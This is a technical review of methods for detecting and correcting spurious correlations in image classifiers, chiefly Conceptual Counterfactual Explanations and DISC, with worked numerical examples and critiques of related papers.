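Abid and colleagues used counting in two medical cases, one of which was a classifier of skin conditions. Its training images of allergic contact dermatitis included 259 of light skin, 137 of intermediate skin and 24 of dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified images of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" had one of the three largest negative weights. The imbalance in the training images makes it plausible that dark skin contributed to these errors. But the classifier was right only 20% of the time overall, so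 it might have made many of the same mistakes on any skin.

The other classifier detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. It was trained on frontal images from the US National Institutes of Health, and Abid and colleagues tested it on images from Stanford, some of them taken from the side. "Lateral view" had the most negative weight in all 150 misclassified side views they sampled.

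Both counts are less surprising than they look, because the limits allow a negative weight only for a concept that is present. Every image in these samples contained the concept, which competed only with the other concepts the detectors found there. The X-ray case also isn't a spurious correlation, since the training set had no side views. The remedy is to collect side views, rather than to break a link like the one between dogs and snow.

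CCE outputs a list of weighted concepts but doesn't carry out either remedy. Abid and colleagues leave it to later work to study whether such lists help people remove biases. Because CCE doesn't need the training data, a hospital can use it to examine a classifier bought from someone else. But without that data, CCE can't check how often snow accompanies dogs in the training set or change that proportion. Wu and colleagues' DISC, which came a year later, uses the training data both to score concepts by how unstable their influence is and to retrain the classifier.

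### Whether the correction reveals the cause

When CCE shows that adding snow to the representation would correct a mistake, that doesn't establish that the lack of snow caused it. If a model relies on snow to recognize dogs, adding enough snow to the representation may correct its prediction for a dog that it missed because of an odd pose.

The elephant scenario suggests that this happens. The model trained on elephants with buildings recognised 82% of elephants near buildings and 72% of elephants elsewhere. A building in every picture would therefore have cut the error rate from 28% to about 18%, removing roughly a third of the mistakes. CCE put "building" in the top three for all of the mistakes. The one-third estimate is rough because each accuracy comes from only 50 images. In the snow scenario, the accuracies were 76% with snow and 12% without, so the missing snow probably did cause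 most of the mistakes.

The best evidence for CCE comes from an experiment in which Abid and colleagues caused the model's mistakes themselves. They gradually removed the colour from 25 photographs of Granny Smith apples and tested a network trained on ImageNet, where these apples are always green. As the apples turned grey, the network's confidence in the correct label fell and the CCE score for "greenness" rose on average, though a few images didn't follow the trend.

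Adding the vector for snow may also differ from adding snow. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, point out that a linear classifier such as a support vector machine is trained to separate two sets of images, and the direction that separates them best can differ from the direction in which the concept moves them. Suppose that snow raises the first of two numbers by 1 and leaves the second alone, so that its true direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that both numbers vary with the lighting, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear separator subtracts much of the second number to cancel out the lighting, giving the direction (0.78, −0.62). This direction detects snow well, but a step along it also lowers the second number, which real snow wouldn't do. If the image classifier uses a low second number as evidence for "dog", the method will wrongly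 attribute that effect to snow.

Pahde and colleagues tested this by adding timestamps to skin images and brightness to hand X-rays, so that they could compare each image with and without the concept. A simpler vector, the average representation of images with the concept minus the average of those without, was closer to the true direction at every layer, although the support vector machine was better at telling the images apart. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) draws the same distinction between where a concept can be detected and where the network writes it. CCE uses support vector machines for both its limits and its additions, but it could use the difference of averages for the additions.

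The vector may also represent something other than its label. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a detector for a concept such as "horse", collected 50 horseless images that it wrongly accepted, and used those as the positive examples for a second detector, which was trained without any images of horses. Across 148 concepts, these second detectors still classified images for the real concept correctly 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for ordinary detectors. They used a different network from Abid and colleagues, but the result suggests that the 70% cut-off for admitting a concept to the CCE bank is too low to guarantee that a vector represents the concept it is named after. Because vectors for different concepts also overlap, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Explaining Explainability* checking whether the vectors for related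 concepts are as similar as expected.

Adding the concept to images is a more convincing check. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, suspected that a version of CLIP trained on ImageNet recognised fire trucks by the firemen. They generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a peafowl", and the model recognised the bird in all of them. In another 1,000 images, of firemen and a peafowl, it recognised the bird in 5.3% and predicted "fire truck" in 93.4%. The two sets probably differ in other ways, such as the size of the bird, but the effect is too large for that to matter much. A CCE user could run the same test on any concept with a high weight if an image generator can draw it.

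### Spurious signals that nobody suspects

The bank contained every concept planted in the CCE tests. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how explanations perform when the user does not know what to look for. They planted three signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Adding a signal to an image of another class switched the resulting models' prediction to the class associated with that signal more than 85% of the time.

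The concept method Adebayo and colleagues tested was TCAV, not CCE. TCAV measures the share of a class's images for which a small step along a concept vector raises the class score, and the user chooses which concepts to try. When they tried the planted concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tried only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for a faulty model didn't differ detectably from those for a sound one, even when the faulty model relied almost entirely on a hospital tag.

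They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a faulty model was 4 among people who saw only its predictions, 3 among those who saw TCAV scores without a warning about spurious signals, and 2 among those who saw the scores with the warning. Only this last group rejected the model. The heat maps and the lists of influential training images didn't lead people to reject it, even with a warning.

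This objection applies less strongly to CCE. CCE searches the whole bank, so the user doesn't have to suspect snow as long as "snow" is in the bank. If it isn't, the result depends on whether the bank contains similar concepts. A general bank that lacks "bed" still has "sofa" and "headboard", but a bank of hand bones has nothing resembling a hospital tag. CCE's bank does include "stripes" and "blurriness", though Adebayo and colleagues didn't test CCE on their signals.

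A longer list would help, but *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) reports that some concept explanations become less reliable as irrelevant concepts are added to the bank. In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, Baia and Cavallaro (2025) examined CounTEX, a text-based successor to CCE, on a classifier of private and public photographs. With its fixed list, CounTEX tended to give repetitive explanations that mentioned things not in the picture. Their alternative has one model describe the photograph, then tests the effect of removing each thing in the description. This keeps the explanation tied to the picture, but the method could never name something missing from it, such as snow when the picture shows a dog on a lawn.

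CCE also needs mistakes to work on. If every dog in the validation set stands in snow, the model makes few mistakes on dogs and CCE has little to explain. The method that led Păduraru and colleagues to the firemen avoids this by examining the classifier's weights. They train a linear layer on CLIP's representations, so the weights w_k for class k lie in the same space as the text vector m_i of a concept, and they score each concept by

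$$s_{k,i}=w_k\cdot m_i-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot m_i,$$

after removing concepts that describe a class. A high score means that the concept pulls much harder towards class k than towards some other class. The candidates come from automatic captions of the training images, so nobody has to think of "firemen" in advance. A caption is unlikely to mention a slight blur in the background, though.

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that doesn't need a list of concepts. The agent, built on a language model, proposes what a classifier might rely on, generates or edits images to test that hypothesis, and revises it if the classifier's scores don't fit. On 130 artificial models with planted dependencies, its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier automated methods.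 It also found previously unreported dependencies in real models, such as CLIP's use of classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers. In ten further models that each depended on two attributes, it found both in four of the five that required them together, but in only one of the five that accepted either. Li and colleagues think it tends to stop searching after it finds one. They also warn that the agent inherits biases from its language model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and it did worse on dependencies that run against common associations. A newer model would probably do better, but it may well also miss signals that people wouldn't think to test.

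Sparse autoencoders don't depend on such guesses, because they extract concepts from a network before anyone names them. *Position* (2025) argues that this makes them useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are worse than other tools at acting on known ones. So far, the evidence mostly shows them rediscovering known concepts. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recovered known anatomical features of fish and butterflies, and left the search for unknown ones to future work. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* found that a vision transformer used graffiti to recognise freight cars and bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had reported.

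## Scoring concepts by how unstable their influence is

DISC looks for spurious concepts by splitting the training images into subsets and comparing how strongly each concept pulls the classifier towards a class in each subset. Every photograph of a cat shows a cat but only some show a bed, so Wu and colleagues expect the shape of a cat to pull about equally in every subset, and a bed to pull strongly among indoor photographs and weakly among outdoor ones. Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations needs misclassified images to explain, whereas DISC computes its scores from the training set while the network is still learning.

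### Dividing the training images into environments

Wu and colleagues first train an ordinary network, run every training image through it, and record its internal representation and prediction for each image. They use both to cluster the images of each class separately, and do this only once. Their clustering method, a Gaussian mixture model, treats the images as points from k overlapping clouds and estimates the centre and spread of each cloud.

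An environment combines one cluster from each class. If G_j^(y) is cluster j of class y, environment j is

$$G_j=\bigcup_{y}G_j^{(y)},\qquad j=1,\dots,k.$$

Each environment needs both cats and dogs, because if it contained only cats, everything in the pictures would look like evidence for "cat". No cat cluster belongs with a particular dog cluster, so DISC shuffles the cluster numbers at every epoch (one pass through the training data). On MetaShift, Wu and colleagues use two clusters per class, and these closely match the annotated groups. One shuffle therefore pairs the cats on beds with the dogs on benches and the cats on sofas with the dogs near bicycles, and the other swaps the dogs.

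Including the predictions lets the clusters reflect the network's errors as well as the images' appearance. Cats that the network mistakes for dogs probably appear without a bed, so they may form their own cluster. The idea comes from *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which finds groups of images on which a classifier does badly by fitting a mixture model to representations, labels and predictions together. In 1,235 test settings, which included photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings and each had at least one known group to find, Domino identified 36% of the groups. This was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but it still missed most of them.

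DISC also has fewer errors to work with, because Wu and colleagues cluster the training images, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues fit their model on images held out from training. An ordinary network trained for long enough on Waterbirds classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, so its predictions add almost no information beyond the class labels.

### From gradients to a score

The next step asks how the network's last layer would change if it learned from one environment alone. This layer has a row of weights W_y for each class y, and the class score is W_y · b(x) plus a constant, where b(x) is the representation from the layer before. The gradient of the loss with respect to these weights gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For environment j, Wu and colleagues define

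$$M_j=\nabla_W\;\frac{1}{|G_j|}\sum_{(x,y)\in G_j}\ell\big(f(x),y\big),$$

a table of numbers with one row per class, each row as long as b(x). They multiply each row by the concept vector c_i, which gives the concept tendency score of concept i for class y in environment j:

$$\tau_{ij}^{(y)}=c_i\cdot M_j^{(y)}.$$

They then assign the concept to the class with the largest total score, and take the variance of that class's scores across environments as the concept sensitivity S_i:

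$$y_i'=\arg\max_y\sum_{j=1}^{k}\tau_{ij}^{(y)},\qquad S_i=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(\tau_{ij}^{(y_i')}-\bar\tau_i\Big)^2,$$

where τ̄_i is the mean of the k scores in the variance.

Suppose that DISC has three environments and has assigned three concepts to "cat". Counting a pull towards "cat" as positive, the scores might be these:

| Concept | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Mean | Variance |
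|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.127 |
| Wrinkle | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| Ears | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

For "bed", the differences from the mean are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, so the variance is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04)/3 = 0.127. Most of the beds are presumably in environment 1. "Ears" has the largest average pull of the three concepts but by far the smallest variance, so DISC treats it as a stable feature and "bed" as the concept most likely to be spurious. "Wrinkle" has the second-highest variance, perhaps because bedding is wrinkled.

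The variance depends on the size of the scores as well as their consistency. If "ears" scored 5, 4.5 and 5.5, they would still vary by only 10% either way, but their variance would be 0.167 and "ears" would outrank "bed". A real feature the network is learning quickly can therefore look more suspicious than a spurious one it is learning slowly.

Sampling also adds to the variance. To save time, DISC estimates each gradient from a small batch of images instead of the whole environment, and two random batches differ even when their environments are identical. Suppose individual images' contributions have a standard deviation of 1, and DISC scores batches of 16, the batch size Wu and colleagues use for training on ISIC. With three identical environments, the expected variance is (1 − 1/3)/16 = 0.042, more than that of "wrinkle" in the example. Adding up scores over many epochs doesn't remove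 this effect, because chance differences raise the expected variance in every epoch.

### Where the errors enter, and a question of sign

Predictions appear explicitly only in the clustering, but errors also shape the gradient. With the usual cross-entropy loss, if p_y(x) is the probability the network gives to class y, and t_y(x) is 1 for an image that belongs to class y and 0 for any other, the tendency score works out as

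$$\tau_{ij}^{(y)}=\frac{1}{|G_j|}\sum_{x\in G_j}\big(p_y(x)-t_y(x)\big)\,\big(c_i\cdot b(x)\big).$$

Each image contributes in proportion to the network's error on it multiplied by how far its representation extends along the concept vector. An image of a cat on a bed contributes nothing if the network already recognizes the cat with full confidence.

A low sensitivity is ambiguous. Wu and colleagues say in their slides that training an ideal model on different subsets wouldn't change how important each concept is, and they call this a necessary condition. A network that has memorised its training images also meets the condition, because its errors, and so all its tendency scores, are close to zero. On ISIC, the average sensitivity of the three most suspicious concepts fell almost to zero under DISC but rose and stayed high under ordinary training. This fits the claim that DISC reduces reliance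 on these concepts, but only performance on new images can rule out memorisation.

The formula also contains a puzzle about direction. Take an environment with two cats on beds and two dogs elsewhere. Suppose that each cat's representation extends 2 units along the "bed" vector and each dog's 0, and that the network gives "cat" a probability of 60% for both cats. The score of "bed" for "cat" is then

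$$\frac{(0.6-1)\times2+(0.6-1)\times2+0+0}{4}=-0.4.$$

The score of "bed" for "cat" is −0.4. It is negative because the loss gradient points towards higher loss, and the network would lower its loss by treating beds as evidence for cats. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the score of "bed" for "dog" is +0.4. Choosing the class with the larger total would therefore assign "bed" to "dog".

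The proof in Wu and colleagues' appendix uses the negative gradient, which gives +0.4 for "cat" and assigns the bed correctly. Changing the sign always changes the assigned class, except when there is a tie, but it doesn't change the variance of any class's scores. With two classes, the sensitivity also stays the same, because one class's scores mirror the other's. With the 62 classes of FMoW, the sensitivity can change, because DISC would take the variance of a different class's scores.

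The printed sign would cause serious problems in the retraining step, where DISC blends images of a concept into the classes it hasn't assigned the concept to. DISC would blend beds into pictures of cats and strengthen the correlation it was supposed to break. The slides multiply the gradient by an unexplained factor λ, which would correct the sign if it were negative. The instructions that Wu and colleagues published with their code don't mention the sign. However, the reported results assign "bed" to "cat" and "bamboo" to "landbird", so the experiments probably used the negative gradient and the error is probably only in the printed formula.

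Even with the right sign, the assignment of a concept to a class can be unreliable. Ordinary training settles when the gradient averaged over the whole training set is about zero. The environments together make up that set, so their gradients then roughly cancel out, and the total gives little information about which class a concept belongs to. DISC avoids much of this problem by scoring concepts from the start of training, when the gradient still reflects what the network is about to learn. However, it assigns each concept to only one class, although in a task with many classes, "grass" might be a shortcut for both cows and sheep.

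### What DISC flags

The test sets have known spurious attributes, so the scores can be checked against them. For landbirds in Waterbirds, the three most sensitive concepts were "bamboo", "forest" and "flowerpot". The first two are the dataset's land backgrounds. For cats in MetaShift, they were "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain". DISC's search also included "cat", "ear" and "paw", which rightly didn't rank in the top three. "Sofa" didn't make the top three, although 231 of the 611 training cats appear with one.

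On ISIC, the match is looser. Wu and colleagues added up each concept's sensitivity over the training epochs and got the highest totals for "dotted" (0.056), "stripes" (0.032) and "stained" (0.030). They then measured how strongly each of the seven annotated artefacts goes with the diagnosis in the training images, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. They list these three artefacts among the strongest, and pair each with the flagged concept that resembles it:

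| Flagged concept | Sensitivity, summed over training | Matching artefact | Association with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted | 0.056 | Gel bubbles | 0.184 |
| Stripes | 0.032 | Ruler | 0.411 |
| Stained | 0.030 | Ink | 0.215 |

The pairs are plausible, since the marks on a ruler look like stripes, but the concept with the highest sensitivity is paired with the artefact that has the weakest association of the three. The textures searched also include "bubbly", "lined" and "grid", which seem at least as close to gel bubbles and rulers as the ones that came top. With 58 colours and textures and seven artefacts, it would be fairly easy to find a resemblance after the fact. Dots can also be a genuine sign in a skin lesion, so "dotted" may partly represent something the classifier ought to use.

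Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a network trained on skin images may combine weak correlations from several sources into a considerable bias. DISC scores one concept at a time, so it could give a low score to every contributor to such a bias.

As another check, Wu and colleagues compared the concepts DISC flagged for landbirds with those from Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations and found them similar. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods use concept activation vectors, so any errors in those vectors would affect both.

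### When the bed is missing from the bank

To test DISC with an incomplete bank, Wu and colleagues deleted the concepts they knew to be relevant and ran it again.

| Dataset and class | Deleted concepts | Top three before | Top three after | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, cats | Sofa, bed | Wrinkle, bed, curtain | Fireplace, bedrooms, paisley | −0.2 points |
| Waterbirds, landbirds | Bamboo, forest | Bamboo, forest, flowerpot | Canopy, ground, plant | −0.9 points |

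The replacements mostly describe the same scenes. Wu and colleagues explain that a forest and a canopy share properties such as leaves and greenness, which give them similar concept vectors and may themselves be part of the shortcut. Both losses in accuracy are small. The loss on MetaShift is well within the variation of about 1.4 points between repeated runs, while the loss on Waterbirds is about twice the variation between runs on that dataset.

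The test is mild, though. Without "bed", the bank still contained "bedrooms", "bedclothes", "headboard" and "pillow", and without "forest" it still contained "tree", "bush" and "palm". A harder test would delete all the furniture concepts or all the plant concepts.

The lists also changed more than the deletions can explain. "Wrinkle", "curtain" and "flowerpot" all dropped out, although nobody removed them. If the ranking were stable, "wrinkle" would have stayed first and "curtain" would have moved up when "bed" disappeared. DISC retrains the network on images chosen by the scores, so a different bank leads to a different network and different later scores. Chance may also play a part. Either way, the evidence supports reading the top three as a description of the kind of scene more than as a ranking of particular objects.

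### The number of clusters

The user has to choose k, the number of clusters per class. Wu and colleagues use the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For each image, let r be its average distance to the other images in its cluster and q its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The image's score is

$$\frac{q-r}{\max(q,r)},$$

and the average over all images is the score for the clustering. An image with r = 2 and q = 5 scores 0.6, while one that lies closer to another cluster than to its own has a negative score. The calculation needs no group labels. On most of the datasets, the values of k with better silhouette scores also gave better test performance.

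This led to two clusters per class on MetaShift and three on the other datasets. DISC beat the best competing method over a wide range of k on most datasets, but small values generally worked best. Wu and colleagues suspect that with many clusters, the sensitivity picks up insignificant differences between them. Smaller clusters also contain fewer examples of each concept, which makes the scores noisier.

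On Waterbirds, the clusters only partly captured the backgrounds, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the very uneven group sizes. Only 56 of the 1,113 training waterbirds are on land, so giving them a separate cluster does little to improve a mixture model's fit. If land pictures made up about 5% of each of the three clusters, the influence of water backgrounds in general would look as stable across clusters as the influence of beaks.

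DISC may still have found the land backgrounds because there are two of them. If landbirds in bamboo formed one cluster and landbirds in broadleaf forest formed another, "bamboo" and "forest" would both look unstable, even if no cluster contained a landbird on water. The exceptions to the correlation between land and landbirds would then contribute little to the result.

### Whether spurious means unstable

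If every cat in the training set is on a bed, "bed" scores about the same in every environment, just as "ears" does, and DISC can't flag it. MetaShift comes close to this case because every training cat appears with either a bed or a sofa. "Bed" and "sofa" can each look unstable because they alternate, but a broader concept such as "soft furniture" would be present in all the cat images and would look like a feature of cats.

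The opposite mistake can happen with a real feature that only some members of a class show. Suppose the clusters separate cats facing the camera from cats seen from behind, and "eye" scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 in the three environments. Its variance is 0.087, more than three times that of "wrinkle" in the earlier example, although eyes are good evidence of a cat. Medicine has many such features, because a clinical sign can be strong evidence for a disease even if most patients with the disease lack it. DISC acts on its scores automatically during training, so a person who reads the list afterwards cannot prevent such a mistake in that run.

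There is also a mathematical objection to inferring environments from the data. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that images and labels alone can't determine which features are spurious. In their example, two features predict a label, the first correctly in 75% of cases and the second in 85%, and the data come from two environments of equal size. The same mixture could arise in two ways:

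| | First feature is right in | Second feature is right in |
|---|---|---|
| First feature is real, second is spurious | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Second feature is real, first is spurious | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

Each row lists the two environments in order. Mixing the two environments produces the same data in both rows. For instance, both features are right at once in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases, whichever of them is real. A method given only the mixture must give the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them.

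Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with two datasets of coloured handwritten digits. In one, the digit's shape was the real feature and its colour was spurious, and in the other the roles were reversed. The spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10% of the test images. They compared ordinary training with EIIL, which infers environments using an ordinarily trained network, and with IRM, which learns stable features and was given the true environments.

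| Method | Test accuracy, shape is real | Test accuracy, colour is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL treated shape as the real feature in both datasets. Where shape was the spurious feature, it did far worse than ordinary training. EIIL assumes that the ordinary network relies mainly on the spurious feature, which is often but not always true.

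DISC infers its environments differently, so these results don't show how it would do on the same digits. But the proof does apply to its clustering step, which also uses only the images, their labels and a network trained on them. Any further knowledge has to come from elsewhere, and in DISC some of it comes from the person who picks the bank's categories. Searching only colours, textures and natural scenes on Waterbirds rules out parts of the bird as the spurious concept. If the bank for the coloured digits contained only colours, DISC could never identify shape as spurious, which would help with the first dataset and hurt with the second.

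Lin and colleagues recommend dividing the data using additional information about each example, such as its collection date or location. Their method learns the division from this information, and they derive conditions under which it identifies the real features. Satellite images often have a date and location, so a developer could divide the FMoW images by region or year instead of clustering them by appearance. A photograph of a cat on a bed usually has no such information, or none related to beds.

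### Scoring the correction on mistaken images

A more recent score does without environments. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look at how a single gradient step would correct a classifier's mistakes. They leave the network's weights alone and change the representation of the image:

$$b'(x)=b(x)-\eta\,\nabla_{b}\,\ell,$$

where η sets the size of the step. The minus sign is explicit, so the step always goes towards a lower loss. Their concepts come from splitting the representations of image patches into a small number of recurring components, ten per class for Waterbirds, each of which can be present or absent but never negative.

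For a class such as "waterbird", they check which components the step switches on in waterbirds that the network missed (false negatives), and which it switches off in landbirds that it took for waterbirds (false positives). The bias score of a component k is

$$S_k=\tfrac12\big(E_k^{\text{FN}}+E_k^{\text{FP}}\big).$$

The first term is the share of false negatives in which the step switches the component on, minus the share in which it switches it off. The second is the share of false positives in which the step switches the component off, minus the share in which it switches it on. A score of 1 means the step switches the component on for every missed waterbird and off for every image wrongly classified as a waterbird.

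On Waterbirds, components with a score above 0.55 consisted mostly of background, and an automatic labelling model gave them names such as "bamboo" and "sea". Vitry and colleagues removed the components above this threshold from the representation at prediction time. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% without retraining, while removing the same number of random components gave 43.7%. They had chosen the threshold on datasets that included Waterbirds, using their knowledge of the backgrounds, so the improvement is probably inflated.

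Vitry and colleagues reused the same settings on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal averaged 45.4%, but its results varied so much between runs that the comparison is less clear. The flagged components correlated only weakly with gender. Many seemed to represent the length and shape of hair. The researchers think small patches can't capture an attribute spread over the whole face.

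Vitry and colleagues' score shares a weakness with DISC's. They assume that a misclassified image of a waterbird still shows the bird's real features, so what the correction adds is probably spurious. But if reeds hide the beak, the correction may add the beak, which is a real feature. The method also needs enough misclassified images to average over. When a classifier makes few mistakes, they suggest looking for more in deliberately difficult or shifted data.

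## Mixing images of the flagged concept into the other classes

After scoring the concepts, DISC changes the training images so that the suspicious concepts no longer help to tell the classes apart. If "bed" makes the network more likely to predict "cat", DISC blends pictures of beds into the training pictures of dogs. Wu and colleagues call this the cure step. DISC alternates between scoring and blending throughout training.

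### From scores to blended pictures

Each epoch runs as follows:

1. Form new environments and compute every concept's sensitivity from the current network.
2. For each class, turn the sensitivities of the concepts assigned to it into sampling probabilities.
3. Draw a batch of training images from the other classes.
4. Draw a concept image for each training image, using those probabilities, and blend the two. Keep the training image's label.
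5. Update the network on the blended batch.

The probability of drawing concept i on behalf of class y is its share of the total sensitivity,

$$P_i^{(y)}=\frac{S_i\,H_i^{(y)}}{\sum_m S_m\,H_m^{(y)}},$$

where H is 1 if DISC has assigned the concept to class y and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, "bed", "wrinkle" and "ears" had variances of 0.127, 0.027 and 0.002. Before rounding they add up to 0.155, so DISC draws beds 82% of the time, wrinkles 17% and ears 1%.

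This rule has no cut-off, so DISC can draw even concepts with a very small share. One stable concept with a share of 1% does little harm, but a large bank has many such concepts. If DISC had assigned 100 more concepts to "cat", each with a variance of 0.002, they would take 56% of the draws and the share of "bed" would fall to 36%.

The blend itself resembles mixup, except for the label:

$$x'=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x_c,\qquad y'=y,\qquad \lambda\sim\text{Beta}(2,2).$$

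Here x is the training image and x_c is the concept image. With λ = 0.7, a pixel with a brightness of 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the bed picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The result looks like a dog with a faint bed laid over it. Ordinary mixup would also blend the labels, but DISC keeps the full label "dog", which trains the network not to treat the bed as evidence against "dog".

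The gradient from the previous section shows the effect. Two cats on beds and two dogs elsewhere gave "bed" a pull of 0.4 towards "cat", and the dogs contributed nothing because their representations didn't extend along the "bed" vector. Suppose that blending makes each dog extend 1 unit along it, and that the network now gives these dogs a 60% probability of being cats. Leaving the cats as they were, the pull becomes

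$$\frac{0.4\times2+0.4\times2-0.6\times1-0.6\times1}{4}=0.1.$$

The network still gains a little from treating beds as evidence for cats, but only a quarter as much as before.

The Beta(2,2) distribution tends to produce even blends. Draws average 0.5, and 57% fall between 0.3 and 0.7. In 22% of draws, λ is below 0.3, so the bed makes up more than 70% of a picture labelled "dog". Zhang and colleagues used much lighter blending in their ImageNet experiments, where most draws leave one image nearly intact. They found that heavy blending made the network underfit. The published pseudocode for DISC has no step that trains on unblended images.

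Heavy blending, or blending in genuine features such as ears, can produce pictures whose label is wrong or doubtful. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measured the harm from wrong labels on pictures of pasted birds, as in Waterbirds, with a watermark as an additional shortcut. It swapped the backgrounds exactly instead of blending them. Worst-group accuracy was 93.4% when every edited picture kept the right bird, and 63.4% when 5% of them showed a bird of the wrong class under the old label. DISC's blends are less extreme because some of the dog usually remains visible, but its bank for MetaShift includes "cat", and a cat blended into a dog picture comes close to such an error.

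### Adding beds to dogs or removing them from cats

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of remedies, distinguishes methods that remove a spurious feature from methods that add images to balance it. Wu and colleagues chose to add images, arguing that removing a feature can introduce noise and make a network overfit. They cite Khani and Liang's *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020).

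The argument there concerns features that never vary in the training data. Suppose the right answer is 2z₁ + 2z₂, but z₂ is always 0 in training. Nothing in training leads a model that uses only z₁ and z₂ to give z₂ any weight, so for a new case with z₁ = z₂ = 1 it predicts 2 instead of 4. Now add a spurious feature s = z₁ + 1.5z₂. The smallest weights that fit the training data are 1 for z₁ and 1 for s. In the new case s is 2.5, so the model predicts 3.5, which is much closer to 4. Removing s would make this prediction worse. If s were z₁ − 1.5z₂ instead, removing it would improve the prediction.

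The experiments of Khani and Liang don't give DISC much support, though, because DISC aims to raise worst-group accuracy. They trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph wore lipstick, with or without a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings. Removing that input lowered average accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5% but raised accuracy on the worst group, people with earrings and no lipstick, from 33.3% to 59.1%. They also proved that even when a spurious feature is balanced across the classes, whether removing it will help also depends on the genuine features.

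The better argument against removal is practical. The simplest way to remove beds is to discard the pictures that contain them, but every training cat in MetaShift appears with a bed or a sofa, so discarding pictures with either would leave no cats. *S²COPE* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on ISIC images, where coloured patches go with benign lesions. Its filter found 83.4% of the images with patches, and the researchers retrained a classifier without the images the filter selected. They then added a patch to pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognised. The patch made it miss 74.9% of these lesions before the filtering and still 59.9% afterwards. Discarding pictures removes the evidence that patches indicate benign lesions, but it doesn't add any pictures of malignant lesions with patches, which would teach the network to ignore the patches.

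Erasing the spurious object from training images can create a new shortcut. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a network that detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. If the people in the racket pictures were covered with grey boxes, every grey box would appear alongside a racket, and the network could learn to use the boxes to predict rackets instead.

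Their solution is to add and remove both objects, in matching numbers. Take 200 pictures, with these counts before and after:

| Picture contains | Original pictures | Made by removing an object | Made by adding an object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

People and traces of editing are now equally common in images with and without a racket. The method balances the correlation rather than reversing it, because a reversed correlation would penalise the network for detecting a person. Unlike DISC, the method needs an outline of every object in the training images.

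DISC lacks both of these safeguards. It blends beds only into dogs, so a faint, transparent bed always indicates a dog. DISC also blends benches and trees into cats, so an overlay alone doesn't reveal the class, but the kind of overlay does. DISC also doesn't check whether beds have become balanced across the classes. About 62% of the training cats in MetaShift appear with beds, and if 82% of the blended dogs received one, beds might become evidence for dogs. The test images show only shelves, so they wouldn't reveal this.

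Such side effects don't always cancel the benefit. In another experiment, Plumb and colleagues corrected a classifier that relied on aeroplanes to recognise runways. They couldn't turn a street into a runway, so the grey boxes remained correlated with the class. Average precision still rose from 48.9% to 83.2% on unedited pictures, weighted so that aeroplanes were equally common in both classes.

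### Which parts of DISC matter

Wu and colleagues tested three altered versions of DISC. The first draws concept images at random, without using the scores. The second uses the scores to reweight the training images instead of blending concept images into them. The third computes the scores only once, from an ordinarily trained network. The table gives AUROC for ISIC and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets.

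| Version | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1 | 63.7 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| Random concept images | 64.5 | 85.9 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| Reweighting instead of mixing | 62.5 | 81.4 | 32.0 | 35.9 |
| Scores fixed at the start | 68.3 | 86.5 | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Full DISC | 72.6 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 55.1 |

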